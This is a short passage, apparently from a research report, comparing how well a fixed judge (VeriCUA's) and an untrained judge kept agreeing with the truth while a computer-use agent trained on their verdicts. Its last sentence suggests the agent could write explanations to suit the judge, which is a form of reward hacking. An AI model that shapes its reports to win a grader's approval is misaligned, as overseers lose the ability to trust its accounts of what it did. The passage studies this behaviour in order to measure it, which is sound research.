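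VeriCUA's judge held up better. It stayed fixed while the agent learned from its verdicts. Its agreement rate was 4.2 percentage points higher than the untrained judge's in the first half of training and still 3.2 points higher in the second. One possible reason is that it saw screenshots from a real application, which the agent couldn't write to suit the judge the way it could write an explanation.
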